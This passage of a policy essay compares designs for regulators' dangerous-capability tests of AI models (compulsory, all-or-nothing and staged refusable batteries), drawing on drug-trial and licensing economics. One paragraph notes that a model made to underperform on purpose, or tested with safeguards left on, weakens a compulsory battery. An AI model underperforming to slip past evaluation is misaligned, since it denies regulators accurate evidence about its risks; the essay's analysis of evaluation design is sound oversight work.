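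They also outline, but haven't run, a study of audits in which a company promises to spend a certain share of its budget on safety, and the regulator later checks whether it did and penalises it if it didn't. A study of refusable tests would have to let companies refuse and give the regulator a rule for responding.

The results would still be hypotheses to test elsewhere, as Dave and colleagues say of their own findings. In a small trial of an evaluator that sells extra submissions, the market became more concentrated when companies followed fixed rules and less concentrated when language models played the companies. Only two runs used language models, so the difference may be due to chance. But refusal depends even more on strategy, so a simulated refusal rate could reflect the language model's habits more than real companies' habits.

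Singh and colleagues tested licensing rules for AI providers in small experiments. In one, a provider mixed the outputs of three prohibited systems. The provider got a profitable licence when the regulator compared the mixture with each prohibited system separately, but not when the regulator also ruled out mixtures. In another, they trained two image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The rules were meant to prevent classifiers from relying on the background of the picture, which one classifier did often and the other did less. The licence of the classifier that relied less on the background rose to the maximum value of 250, while the other classifier never earned back its entry fee of 15.

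These experiments used real classifiers but did not observe how real companies behave. Singh and colleagues calculated whether entering the market would pay and assumed that providers would act accordingly. Their providers also decide only once, as they would with an all-or-nothing battery.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) has language models play a game in which a regulator either trusts developers or requires verification before deployment. Each player's prompt lists its payoff for every combination of choices. The game therefore compares trust with verification under fixed payoffs and does not include a series of tests.

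Kovařík and colleagues expect AI evaluation to differ in some ways from other kinds of evaluation, so results from economics may not transfer directly. They suggest looking for general proofs of what tests can and can't achieve.

Researchers could start with a cheap laboratory game. They could tell some participants whether their imaginary model is dangerous, pay them according to the evaluator's final estimate, and randomly assign them to one of the three designs. Students would be a poor substitute for AI companies, but the game would show whether participants who know their model is dangerous refuse tests much more often than those who know it is not. The comparison depends most on that difference.

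### When is each design the best choice?

A compulsory battery is easiest to justify when the regulator has legal power and full access, and when developers either know little about their models or have many unrelated reasons to refuse a test. It also gives every developer the same tests, which makes models easier to compare.

Another advantage of a compulsory battery is that the evaluator doesn't have to guess why developers refuse tests. Suppose that, under the staged design, the evaluator believes developers refuse test B for 50% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, when the true rates are 70% and 46%. It will then be far too suspicious of refusers, and the average squared error of its estimates will be 0.112 with the correct rates but 0.140 with the wrong ones, which is the same error as if it had never offered B.

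But a law can force a developer to submit a model without making it cooperate. If the developer leaves the safeguards on and this weakens test B as much as in the earlier example, the compulsory battery leaves an uncertainty of 0.126. That is higher than for any of the refusable designs compared, even the one with many unrelated refusals. A developer that makes its model underperform would weaken the battery similarly. The usefulness of a compulsory battery is therefore limited by the regulator's power to demand proper access, which the European Commission has on paper under Article 92.

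An **all-or-nothing battery** suits an evaluator that has no legal power but can offer something valuable at the end, such as a certificate that customers trust. It works best with uninformed developers because they must commit before seeing any result that might deter them. In the earlier example where a clear result on test B is worth 50, an uninformed developer accepts the whole battery, and the regulator catches 90% of dangerous models. If the developer can take A first and stop without consequence, the regulator catches only 36%.

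If the clear result is worth only 30, the developer refuses the battery, but offering A first would still catch the 36%. An objection to a single test can also leave the evaluator with no results, so an all-or-nothing battery should be short and contain only tests that most developers could reasonably accept.

Staged, refusable tests are most useful when developers know a good deal about their models and those with bad models have a strong reason to refuse them. Drug trials are the best example. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) analyses companies that decide whether to pay for a trial before asking a regulator for approval. It shows that the decision to run a trial is itself evidence that the drug works.

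In their example, a trial costs 1 and approval is worth 100. One company in a hundred has a promising drug with an 80% chance of working, while the others know theirs are useless. Suppose a useless drug has a one in 200 chance of passing. A company with a useless drug expects to earn 0.5 from a trial that costs 1, so it doesn't run one.

| Among 100,000 companies | Drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
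|---|---|---|
| Companies choose whether to run a trial | 47 | 1 |
| Every company must run a trial | 542 | 496 |

The share of approved drugs that are useless is about 2% when trials are voluntary, but would be 92% if every company had to run one. The regulator could set a stricter pass mark to compensate, but would then approve fewer of the drugs that work.

Bates and colleagues prove a general limit that needs no estimate of how many drugs are useless. As long as companies don't lose money on average, the share of approved drugs that are useless is at most

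chance that a useless drug passes × value of approval ÷ cost of the trial.

In the example this gives 50%, well above the true 2%, but the regulator can calculate it without knowing what the companies know. To keep the share below 25%, the regulator should set the chance of passing at a quarter of the trial's cost divided by the value of approval. Approval is worth more for some drugs than others, so the pass mark should vary. For a drug that could earn $100 billion, Bates and colleagues find that the usual American standard of two successful trials is too lenient to offer any assurance.

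Dangerous-capability tests don't yet meet the conditions for this to work, because an AI developer can usually release a model without testing it. Testing also costs too little to deter developers of dangerous models. Test B clears 10% of these models, so its cost would deter their developers only if it exceeded a tenth of what a release is worth. A $1 million test won't deter anyone from seeking permission to sell a model worth $1 billion. The consequences of an alarm would have to deter them instead, and refusing the test would have to mean no release or a restricted one.

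A regulator could also reward developers stage by stage, for example by allowing a wider release after each clear result. Chugg and colleagues show that such rewards have to be smaller if the regulator can't take them back. Under one rule they discuss, a company whose running score of evidence peaks at 100 can receive payments along the way totaling nine times its entry fee. If the regulator pays only at the end, a company that stops at a score of 100 can receive a hundred times its fee. A regulator that can't recall a released model therefore has good reason to grant most of the permission at the end.

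AISI and CAISI can't impose a compulsory battery, so they have to choose between the other two designs. The staged design is better if the developer may object to a single test. If the developer is more likely to withdraw after the first worrying result, the evaluator should ask it to commit to the whole set or withhold the early results.

A government with limited powers could combine the designs by making the screening test compulsory and the deep test refusable. Developers then couldn't refuse the screening test to avoid being offered the deep one, and the government would need to compel only a cheap, unintrusive test. It would still need a refusal rule for the deep test that makes developers with dangerous models either take it or accept restrictions.
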